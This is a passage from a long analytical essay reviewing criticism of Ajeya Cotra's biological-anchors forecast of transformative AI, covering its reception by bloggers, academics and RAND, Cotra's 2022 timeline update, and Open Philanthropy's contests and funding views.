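The same reply disputed Alexander's claim that the kind of change in method Yudkowsky expected had not happened. In 2024 developers found that models give better answers when they use more computation to answer a question, a technique known as test-time compute. Alexander thought this had changed the trend in the length of tasks AI could do, but by too little to explain Cotra's error. His critic thought it was exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had meant, because progress no longer came mainly from larger training runs.

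As evidence, the critic said that each GPT model up to GPT-4 had used about a hundred times as much training computation as the one before, while GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4. A note to the post gives 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, only a 2.5-fold increase. The critic got these figures from the AI model Claude, which attributed them to Epoch AI. GPT-5 came out nearly two and a half years after GPT-4, and at Epoch AI's average growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, the largest training runs would have grown about twentyfold in that time.

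The trend can continue even if one company's main model falls behind it, and GPT-4.5, released between the two, used more than 10^26 FLOP according to the same note. Still, the figures show that OpenAI made a much better model without much more training computation. MIRI's high estimate is consistent with this because it includes the later stages of training, where most of the new methods apply. Cotra's model can count such gains as algorithmic progress, but only if somebody changes the rate of that progress after the fact. On this point the critic's argument is stronger than Alexander's, at least for the years since 2023.

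A commenter defended Cotra on the longer term, arguing that test-time compute cannot replace growth in training for long. It gave the field about two years of progress for almost nothing, the commenter said, but it soon costs more than hiring people to do the work. Nobody can yet tell whether this argument is right, because it depends on how quickly the price of running the models falls.

The critic's broader complaint was that multiplying guesses gives a wildly wrong answer if any one guess is wildly wrong, and the critic did not believe anyone could guess the requirements for AGI to within a factor of two. If an estimate has five steps, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the answer is typically wrong by a factor of less than five, which is good for a rough calculation.

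Cotra's forecast can tolerate an error much larger than a factor of five in the compute requirement, since a factor of five moves the date by only about two years at her average growth rate. Misjudging algorithmic progress by a factor of 2.3 a year is more serious, because the error compounds to a factor of about 4,000 after ten years. Cotra had allowed for huge errors in the anchors but none in algorithmic progress, yet the critic was harshest about the anchors and said little about algorithms.

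The critic judged the debate by its result, concluding that Cotra was wrong and Yudkowsky was right. Alexander also credited Yudkowsky, who had expected AI before the 2050s, either because deep learning would succeed sooner or because somebody would find a better method. This verdict is premature, because TAI had not arrived when the critic or Alexander wrote. Cotra's model gave TAI about an 8% chance of arriving by 2030, so its arrival that year would be strong evidence against her forecast but would not contradict it. Yudkowsky named no year, so TAI in 2040 would have fit his forecast almost as well.

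### An estimate that fits any year

In the comments on Alexander's essay, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out another weakness in Cotra's report, which Alexander repeated in *Open Thread 422*. To estimate how far the machine learning of 2020 lagged behind the brain, Cotra had compared other technologies with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. By Schneider-Joseph's account, this gave a lag of about two and a half orders of magnitude, plus or minus one. But these comparisons provide almost no information about the state of machine learning in a particular year, and they would have given nearly the same lag in 2000 or 2040.

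Alexander had not heard the point before and asked whether everyone had missed it. Filan's question about a 1960 forecast had come close, and Cotra had answered that her distribution was wide enough to absorb ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction. (The lag that her published model uses is also smaller than Schneider-Joseph's figure, at one order of magnitude.)

Her answer holds only if algorithms improve as slowly as she assumed. At her rate, ten years of progress lowers the requirement by about one order of magnitude, which is small in a distribution that covers more than twenty. If algorithms improve threefold a year, ten years of progress lowers it by almost five orders of magnitude. Dating the estimate to 2010 instead of 2020 would then lower the requirement in every later year by a factor of about 60,000, and the comparison with kidneys and leaves doesn't show which starting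 year is right.

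## How far did academic researchers take it up?

Academic researchers cited the report but seldom examined its argument. Most of the critics before Schneider-Joseph wrote on blogs and forums or at Open Philanthropy's request. Schneider-Joseph made his objection in the comments on a blog, more than five years after the report came out.

Cotra seems never to have published the report in a journal, at a conference or on arXiv, the free repository where machine-learning researchers post most of their papers. This is an inference from how others refer to it. In October 2024 Open Philanthropy listed the report first among its staff's writings on AI timelines and named no journal or conference for it, though it mentioned that Cotra had given conference talks. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) still gave her LessWrong post as the place to find the report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting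 and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND.

Citation counts would be an unreliable measure of the report's influence, because some works cite the whole report and others cite only one part. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) lists the first of the report's four parts under that part's title. One online bibliography has a separate entry for the part in which Cotra gives her timelines and answers objections, while the RAND review cites the report as a whole. An index could count these as three works. How papers used the report is a better guide to its influence.

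### Dates and numbers

Some papers mention the report only as one forecast among several. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarizes Cotra's method in a few lines and gives her median as 2052, with a 15% chance by 2036, alongside Davidson's median of 2043. It cites these dates to show that forecasts differ widely, so it does not assess whether hers is sound.

METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) mentions the report in its survey of related work. It credits Carlsmith and Cotra with relating training computation to the "effective horizon length" of the tasks that transformative AI would have to do. This description blurs the difference between Cotra's horizon and METR's, as Alexander later did.

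*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation could affect the economy, takes its estimate of the computation required to train AGI from Cotra's report. It uses 10^36.5 FLOP as a rough central estimate, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41. That central figure is about a hundred times her own median, enough to delay her forecast by six years or more. The range also leaves out at least a quarter of her probability, mainly from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. The paper calls the number highly uncertain, but using it still means relying on Cotra's subjective weights.

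Two of the paper's authors, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, had criticized parts of the report on the forums, Erdil over the evolution anchor and Barnett over hardware prices. They still used the report's estimate, perhaps because they had no better one. The paper is further work by people already in the debate, so it doesn't show that economists elsewhere had taken up the report.

Cotra may have influenced economists indirectly through Davidson, whose model starts from her estimates of training requirements. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), an economic growth paper, lists his report among its references, but that alone does not show that her numbers affected the paper's results.

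### A paper that tested the argument

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) goes through Cotra's reasoning and replaces parts of it. Ari Allyn-Feuer has a doctorate in bioinformatics and directs AI products at the drug company GSK. Ted Sanders has a doctorate in applied physics and is a research engineer at OpenAI. Their paper is on arXiv, but they wrote it for an essay contest run by Cotra's employer, Open Philanthropy, which therefore prompted this test of her reasoning too.

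They thought she had badly underestimated the brain. As they reconstruct her figure, the brain has 10^15 synapses, each passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal counts as one operation. They objected that real neurons are far more complicated than the units of an artificial network. In a 2021 study, Beniaguev and colleagues had needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to reproduce the signals of a single neuron from the cortex. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also argued that a neuron computes when it "decides" to stay silent as well as when it fires, and it could fire about 100 times a second. Starting from Cotra's 10^15 to 10^16, they got

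(10^15 to 10^16) × 1,000 × 100 = 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second

However, they thought she was too pessimistic about training. They saw no need for the vast sets of separate examples in her neural-network anchors, because people learn from one continuous stream of experience. They preferred the lifetime anchor. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so their upper estimate of the brain's computation per second gives a total of 10^30 FLOP.

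This is about 30,000 times less than Cotra's median requirement. Under her price and spending trends, a developer could afford it before 2040 even if algorithms did not improve. Their second estimate, built from figures published by the chip company Cerebras, was 8 × 10^34 FLOP, close to her median. They accused her of a massive underestimate, but neither of their training totals is much higher than hers.

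They still gave transformative AGI only a 0.4% chance by 2043, partly because the contest required AI to do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less. The cost of running the system therefore matters as well as the cost of training it. The table compares the two using Cotra's numbers, with running costs based on the price of computation she expected for 2025.

| | Cotra | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders |
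|---|---|---|
| Computation to run the system, FLOP per second | 10^16 | 10^20 to 10^21 |
| Computation to train it, FLOP | 3 × 10^34 (median) | 10^30, or 8 × 10^34 by the second method |
| Cost of running it for an hour | About $90 | About $1 million to $9 million |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that matching the brain's computation would cost about $1 million an hour on 2023 hardware, and set a threshold of $25. They expected hardware to improve by a factor of 100 at most within 15 years, which is close to the factor of 64 from Cotra's trend. The cost falls below $25 by about 2030 with Cotra's estimate of the brain's computation, but with theirs it stays far above $25 in 2043, unless AGI needs much less computation than a brain.

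By their own estimate, that possibility is substantial. They thought it 80% likely that AGI would need computation within four orders of magnitude of what the brain uses, in either direction, and the bottom of that range is close to Cotra's 10^16. Their case for the higher number also has a gap, because imitating a neuron in detail may take far more computation than doing its job. Simulating every circuit in a pocket calculator, for example, would take a great many operations to add two numbers, which a computer can do in one. Some of the proteins in a synapse may keep the cell alive or help it grow, and an artificial network would not need to copy them.

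Their defence of the lifetime anchor is no stronger. Cotra had objected that evolution prepares the brain before birth, and they replied that the genome, at a few billion bits, is too small to hold the results of so much computation. But even a short result can take a very long search to find, so the genome's size limits how much information evolution could store there without limiting how much searching evolution did.

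They also saw a new difficulty in the lifetime anchor. A person learns a profession over 20 or 30 years, and much of that learning happens in sequence, because each attempt depends on the result of the last. A faster computer doesn't speed up attempts that take a fixed amount of time, such as baking a hundred soufflés one after another. If AI had to learn like this, a system that started in 2043 might not be a competent chemist until 2073. They gave a 40% chance that somebody would find a faster way in time. Cotra's answer to Filan about long training runs was that developers can process many examples at once, but this does not help with a single lifelong example.

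The 0.4% is the product of ten such probabilities, including 16% for the running cost falling far enough and 70% for avoiding a derailing war. Even if that fall in cost were certain, the other estimates would allow only 2.5%. The authors admitted that a framework like this is "almost fated to produce low odds". The 0.4% is therefore a poor measure of how much their criticism of Cotra matters. The useful part is the comparison of training with running, which her model leaves out.

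### The view from RAND

Sarma and colleagues call Cotra's model the most influential of the compute-based forecasts. They object that it assumes without demonstrating that brain-scale computation would produce AGI. They add that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested either her model or Davidson's. Language models drafted most of the RAND review, which human researchers directed and checked. Cotra and Kokotajlo commented on it.

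The review's complaint about testing is right if "systematic" testing requires an independent team to rebuild the model and check the code. Hobbhahn, Hadshar and Crox had each done part of that work. The review's claim that modest changes to the biological estimates can move the date by decades is exaggerated, unless "modest" means several orders of magnitude. When Hobbhahn cut the model's computation thirtyfold, the median moved by only eight to ten years.

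The review cites Lin and Yudkowsky as examples of thoughtful criticism of Cotra's central assumptions. Both published on forums, and Lin was one of Open Philanthropy's reviewers. A detailed, unsolicited critique by a neuroscientist, an economist or a machine-learning academic outside effective altruism is hard to find. One may exist, but the review cites none, though it covers the whole field and was written more than five years after the report.

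### Why was there so little?

Cotra told Filan why she didn't publish the report officially, but whether its draft status also put academics off is conjecture. Her request for limited sharing probably mattered little, since it was aimed at social media posts and didn't stop a neuroscientist from reading the report or replying to it.

The report's length may also have discouraged academics from using it, though Epoch AI believed that the report had strongly influenced AI safety researchers even if few people had read all of it. Papers that quote only the median date are weak evidence that few people read the whole report, because researchers also cite short papers for a single number.

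In August 2022 a LessWrong post urged forum writers to put their best work on arXiv, where more researchers would find it and could cite it without seeming to belong to an odd group. One commenter, who had summarized evidence for companies and governments as a research consultant, said that anything missing from Google Scholar and similar indexes was almost always left out of these summaries. This is direct evidence that a document's format can exclude it from at least that kind of summary. Another commenter described a forum post that became an arXiv paper and received more than fifty citations, though nobody knows how many it would have received otherwise.

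Posting there was harder than the argument suggested. The moderators rejected one researcher's converted post because it was a "blog post", then rejected a properly typeset version without giving a reason. Two other authors spent roughly 150 hours between them turning a post into a paper. A commenter on a later forum post, *Publish or Perish*, doubted that such work was always worth the time and thought the claim that academics don't read blogs was obviously false.

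Format can't be the whole explanation, because the papers described above cite Cotra's report even though it was in a Google Drive folder. An arXiv version might have brought more citations, but most of these researchers still had no need to test her argument for their papers.

Karnofsky blamed the lack of a field devoted to forecasting transformative AI, and he doubted that the question even suited one. It seemed to him more like predicting who will win an election or trading shares than like studying how governments and voters interact or why recessions happen. Academics are rewarded mainly for the second kind of work, so on this view nobody's career depended on checking Cotra's date.

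But journals do publish research on when advanced AI will arrive. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published surveys of AI researchers' predictions in 2018 and 2025, and the *International Journal of Forecasting* published results in 2025 from the tournament Hadshar had used. These papers study people's forecasts with methods that referees already know how to judge, whereas it is less obvious who could referee a model that combines neuroscience, learning theory and chip prices. Karnofsky's explanation is more convincing in this narrower form, though it is still a guess about what academics would have done. His own organisation had also produced the report, so the lack of a relevant field was a more comfortable explanation for him than the possibility that experts did not find the report worth answering.

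He raised the second possibility himself, that the real experts "find the whole thing so silly that they're not bothering to engage". Some AI researchers do reject the question, arguing that AI is becoming excellent at some tasks while staying poor at others, so there may be no single threshold to forecast. Dietrich Vollrath and another economist who reviewed Davidson's work thought explosive growth very unlikely, and anyone who believes that has little reason to argue about whether it will start in 2040 or 2060. None of this shows that academics read Cotra's report and dismissed it.

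Vollrath's review shows that a sceptical academic would write a serious response when a funder asked for one. Sarma and colleagues want public agencies and private donors to pay for independent tests of models like Cotra's, and to bring in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology. If such people accepted the money and did the work, that would suggest they had stayed away from the report partly because they lacked a reason to engage with it, and not just because they were sceptical.

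## Which criticisms changed how the report was used?

The best record of what changed Cotra's mind is a post she wrote herself. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, from August 2022, she moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, gave her reasons, and thanked the people who had helped her reach some of them. Her chance of TAI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. In terms of odds, that is an increase by a factor of

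(0.35 ÷ 0.65) ÷ (0.15 ÷ 0.85) ≈ 3

This means she thought what she had seen and worked out since 2020 was about three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

The first seven reasons in the table made her date earlier, and she listed them roughly in order of importance. The last two made it later, and she considered them much weaker.

| Reason | Effect | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
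| Automating AI research may be enough to transform the world | Smaller model, shorter horizon | Shulman, Christiano and others |
| The first transformative models may not need to learn new skills efficiently | Short horizons more plausible | Shulman, Kokotajlo and others |
| A scaled-up language model deserves an anchor of its own | More weight on a horizon of about one second | Her own rethinking |
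| Investment, and AI itself, will speed up research | Faster progress in hardware and algorithms | Shulman raised it, Davidson researched it |
| Deep learning kept improving with scale | Slightly more confidence in the whole approach | New results |
| AI did better on some tests than forecasters expected | Earlier, but she was unsure by how much | New results |
| Computation was already cheaper in 2020 than she had assumed | Nearly ten times more FLOP per dollar at the start | Correction of her own figures |
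| Large models need more data than she had assumed | Later | New results |
| Companies had found few valuable uses for language models | Later | Her own observation |

In 2020 Cotra imagined a model that could do almost any job a person can do remotely, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of machine-learning researchers might be enough. If people would need ten years to learn how to train an AI scientist, AI systems that made their research ten times faster would cut that to one year. Automating one field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them.

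This weakened Cotra's main argument for long horizons, that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. She had seen little evidence that anyone could train such a model cheaply. But she now thought that models without this ability could speed up AI research first and more efficient learners could come later. Kokotajlo had argued for short horizons since 2020, and she ended up closer to his position, largely because she had adopted a less demanding definition of "transformative".

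Most of the people Cotra thanked were already close to the project. Christiano had been one of the report's technical advisers, Davidson was a colleague, and Shulman had links to Open Philanthropy. Kokotajlo is the clearest example of a forum critic who influenced her. She didn't name Yudkowsky or any of the commissioned reviewers in her thanks.

Two of the more technical corrections nearly cancel each other out. At the average growth rate in her 2020 forecast, ten times more FLOP per dollar makes the date about three years earlier. The correction for data came from DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study, which found that the training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, not to its 0.8th power. One commenter put the best ratio at about 30 pieces of data per parameter. For Cotra's brain-sized network, that gives

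30 × 3 × 10^14 ≈ 9 × 10^15 examples

instead of 6.5 × 10^14. Training would take about 14 times as much computation, which makes the date three or four years later. Most of the ten-year shift must therefore come from her other reasons.

None of them directly corrects the rate of algorithmic progress, the input that later proved furthest off. A reader asked whether she still expected algorithms to halve the compute requirement every two and a half years, since newer data suggested every year. Her point about investment and AI speeding up research implies faster progress in future, but it doesn't change the estimate of past progress. Hobbhahn's case for a faster rate came out only after the update.

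Cotra also said she had an incentive to change her mind slowly, because a large revision would make her earlier view look less reasonable. But she faced social pressure in the other direction too, since most of her friends and colleagues expected AI soon. For two years she had constantly heard that her date was too late and very rarely that it was too early, although she thought almost everyone outside her circle would say the opposite. She admitted she had been less curious about their objections than she should have been. Her update is therefore better evidence of which critics reached her than of which had the best arguments.

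### Were the new uses really new?

Many readers came to treat the report as a model to fill in with their own numbers. Criticism gave them different numbers to enter but didn't start the practice, which Cotra had invited from the start by releasing the spreadsheets and code. In a passage on algorithmic progress that Hadshar quotes, she wrote that she expected that "many readers will want to change my assumptions here".

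In a reply to Yudkowsky's December 2025 post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Kokotajlo said he had gone through the spreadsheet, adjusted each input until he thought it was more accurate, and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why anyone should trust a method that gives 2030 or 2050 equally easily. He suspected that people start with a date they find plausible and then look for inputs that produce it. Kokotajlo agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe, but said that working with the model had changed his intuitions. He regarded his later work as building on Cotra's. Another participant thought it obviously didn't and found it odd that he credited her.

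*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* still used Cotra's 2020 median in 2025, nearly three years after she had revised it.

The report was also treated as a set of bounds early on. Its date was a soft upper bound from the start, and in May 2021 Cotra told AXRP that affordability was a proxy and that TAI could come either earlier or later. Karnofsky then wrote an essay that made bounding the main reason to use the report. He has since said that the essay gave the views he held in November 2021 and, broadly, for several years before. Yudkowsky published his criticism in December 2021, so it can't have caused the change. Other criticism probably affected the presentation, since Karnofsky wrote the essay partly in answer to it.

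The report also came to be used as one input among several, though the evidence for this change is more mixed. Cotra recalled in her update that the model's results in 2020 were close to her overall view, because other ways of thinking about the question gave her little reason to change them. Karnofsky, however, was already using the report alongside surveys and other Open Philanthropy research in September 2021, and by early 2022 Kokotajlo was complaining about people who averaged Cotra's date with others.

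The data correction started an argument about how much to rely on the anchors. One reader did not see how discovering a more efficient way to train models could make TAI arrive later, since developers could still use the old way. Another explained that Cotra starts with a network the size of a brain and asks how much data it needs, so a higher data requirement raises the cost of training. The first reader replied that this makes sense only for someone who relies mainly on the anchors, and that someone who treats them as a loose starting point should pay more attention to the gain in training efficiency.

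By 2025, forecasters also had METR's measurements, which did not exist in 2020 and which they could use whether or not they accepted any objection to the report. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, an AI safety researcher called compute-based forecasting the worst method "except all those other approaches that have been tried". The researcher relied most on METR's measurements and on work that built on Cotra's report.

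Criticism had a more visible effect on what people read. The LessWrong book *The Carving of Reality* includes Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay on biological anchors as a shorter replacement for both Cotra's draft and Yudkowsky's attack on it. The book's readers therefore learn about the forecast and the case against it together, from a writer who was half persuaded by each.

### Objections that left no mark

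Some criticisms, such as Kokotajlo's about the highest estimates and Roodman's about multiplying the distributions, received reasoned answers but didn't change the forecast. Yudkowsky got a long reply from Karnofsky and a comment from Cotra, yet he wrote in the discussion of his 2025 post that his critique had "roughly zero impact" on Open Philanthropy. The documents mostly support him. In her update, Cotra still rejected the idea that discovering "a deep core of intelligence" would cause a sudden jump, which is close to the kind of breakthrough he had in mind.

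Cotra responded only indirectly to Lin's doubts about scaling. Four months after Lin's review, Cotra wrote that deep learning could have stalled over the previous two years but had not, which made her modestly more confident that scaling would work. That progress does make scaling more likely to work, but it does not measure the brain's "special sauce", which Lin had wanted researchers to estimate.

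Cotra and Open Philanthropy do not appear to have directly answered several other objections. Barnett and Hobbhahn both wanted ranges instead of single values for the trends. Cotra's update discusses how investment might change the trends but does not address that proposal. She did say that hardware prices had fallen at roughly the rate she forecast, which partly answers Barnett's doubts about that rate.

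The comparison between natural and engineered devices also went largely untested. The AI safety researcher who defended compute-based forecasting in 2025 considered the evidence for it "very small and fragile" because it rested mainly on an eight-page document. The researcher suggested adding more devices, writing down exact rules for choosing what to measure, and repeating the comparison for earlier dates such as 1950 and 2000. The last test would directly address the objection about dates that Schneider-Joseph made two months later. The researcher said that few people could do the work and that they had better uses for their time, such as Davidson's model.

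| Objection | Critic | Reply | Documented effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short training examples may be enough | Kokotajlo | Cotra showed him how to enter this in the model | She gave short horizons more weight in 2022 and thanked him |
| AI and investment will speed up research | Shulman | Cotra agreed, and Davidson modelled it | Earlier median for Cotra, and 2043 in Davidson's model |
| The highest estimates need trimming too | Kokotajlo | Cotra said her weights already allowed for this | None found |
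| Multiply the distributions instead of averaging | Roodman | Forum readers defended the average | None found |
| Biology can't date AI | Yudkowsky | Karnofsky and Cotra answered | Roughly none, by Yudkowsky's own account |
| More computation may not be enough | Lin | No direct reply found from Cotra | None found, and Cotra became more confident in scaling |
| The trends need ranges | Barnett, Hobbhahn | No direct reply found from Cotra | Astral Codex Ten endorsed Hobbhahn's version in 2026 |
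| Hardware prices drive the result for 2100 | Luu | A commenter found an error in his figures | Luu corrected his post |
| Rerunning evolution also requires a world | Sempere | Forum readers disputed the size of the omission | None found |
| Comparisons with nature fit any year | Schneider-Joseph | None found from Cotra | Alexander repeated it to his readers |

An objection may still have been good even if the table shows no effect for it. Cotra could have accepted Sempere's objection in full and kept her median, but it is harder to see a good reason for leaving out the ranges.

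### Two invitations to critics

Funders also offered money for better criticism. The Future Fund announced its prize on 23 September 2022. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* appeared five days later, though it is unclear whether it was a prize entry. The essay links to Cotra's report and gives a median date of about 2030, based partly on what networks like GPT-3 can compute in a single step. FTX, which financed the fund, collapsed that November.

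Open Philanthropy launched its own contest in March 2023, asking for arguments that might change its views on when TAI would arrive or how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. It received 135 submissions and awarded six of them a total of $225,000. One winning essay argued that interest rates showed no sign that financial markets expected AI to transform the economy soon. By one entrant's count, the other five were about risk instead of dates. None of the six was mainly about Cotra's report.

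At least two unsuccessful entries did address it. They were Hobbhahn's list of disagreements, which a reader picked out as thoughtful work that had received only one comment, and the paper by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders.

Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for its write-up of the 2022 tournament, which Open Philanthropy called the best recent challenge to its AI worldview. It had not funded the tournament, but in December 2022 it had recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research. Cotra reviewed Hadshar's tournament-based test of her model, but the award was for the tournament as a whole and was not an endorsement of a median of 2090.

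Several readers thought the contest results made Open Philanthropy look less worried about AI at a time when it should have been more worried. One of its employees replied that the winners had not moved the judges' views "a ton". The foundation had asked for challenges, so the winners were unsurprisingly more sceptical of the risks than the judges.

That explains why a winner would disagree with the judges, but not why the disagreement was in one direction. Before the contest, the panel's estimates for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Hobbhahn's best-guess median was 2036, so he put the chance by 2043 above 50%, higher than anyone on the panel. The judges may simply have preferred the other essays. They said that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners, and that they did not endorse every argument in the essays they picked.

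The contest rules listed ways an essay could influence a panelist, such as changing a probability or clarifying a disagreement, and readers asked which essays had done so. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected most of the effort to be wasted, because nobody outside the panel knew which arguments the judges had found useful or rejected. Another commenter, who thought some of the winning essays were weak, recommended Cotra's report, Davidson's model and *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* as excellent work on when powerful AI would appear. The contest had produced no obvious replacement for any of them.

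### Was 2050 Open Philanthropy's official view?

Yudkowsky wrote his 2025 post to check a belief he had been repeating in private. He thought that Open Philanthropy's position in 2020 had centred on Cotra's thirty-year median, that dissent among its leaders mostly favoured later dates, and that these views had determined its funding. He recalled staff telling him in person that Cotra's report and Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI represented the foundation's view, and that his own institute should expect funding decisions based on it. He asked for evidence that people who expected AI sooner, or thought it more dangerous, had controlled substantial money before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, rather than evidence that the foundation had tolerated dissent.

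Despite the disclaimer on Cotra's draft, the replies largely support Yudkowsky on what Open Philanthropy believed. One AI safety researcher, who had worked at a centre it funded, agreed that "~30 year median timelines" was a fair summary for 2020, though it left out a great deal. Karnofsky pointed to his 2021 estimate of 50% by 2060, later than Cotra's own median. He had since moved to more than 50% by about 2031, and he said Kokotajlo had been more correct in one of their exchanges.

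According to a few replies, some people were already considering earlier dates before ChatGPT came out. One person remembered a confidential talk in 2018 at which people close to the foundation took early dates seriously but did not want to say so publicly, for fear of drawing others into AI. Someone who worked on Davidson's model, which gave an earlier date, said that the basic version existed by December 2021 and that the report was essentially finished before ChatGPT's release.

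The sharper disagreement was about money. Several commenters said that the foundation's staff planned for AI to arrive early even when they thought a later date more likely, because they expected to have more influence if it came soon. One cited a 2016 post in which Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years above 10% and said this belief was an important reason he prioritized AI. Karnofsky added that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent a lot of time on what the foundation should do if transformative AI was only ten, five or three years away. He thought that following the advice of people who expected AI soonest would often have made the foundation's grants worse, because many of those people wanted less policy work and faster spending.

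Yudkowsky answered that researchers learn what a funder expects to hear, whatever it says about preparing for other possibilities. The AI safety researcher remembered the foundation trying to prevent this. A staff member had refused to share their own view on one question with grantees, so that the grantees would not adapt their work to it. Yudkowsky also suspected that the superforecasters had been so sceptical because they sensed what Open Philanthropy wanted. A commenter replied that the superforecasters had expected far less spending on training runs than Cotra had publicly forecast, and would have guessed much higher if they had been trying to please the foundation. Yudkowsky accepted this as some evidence that the superforecasters had just been wrong.

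Most of this testimony comes from people recalling events years later, often with their own decisions to defend. The 2016 post is better evidence because Karnofsky wrote it before anyone was arguing about Cotra's forecast date. It shows that the chance that AI would arrive early helped make AI a priority, but not that anyone who thought this the most likely outcome controlled grants, which is what Yudkowsky had asked for.

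If the foundation did plan mainly around early dates, critics of the 2050 median had little chance of changing its grants. Cotra wrote in her 2022 update that she was unsure how much a ten-year shift mattered for decisions. The shift was in theory a reason to move money to AI from other areas, such as preventing pandemics, but the foundation already wanted to spend more on AI risk and lacked the capacity to find and assess enough grants. The biggest change she expected in her own behaviour was to be "more forceful and less sheepish" about the urgency when recruiting people to work on AI safety or policy.
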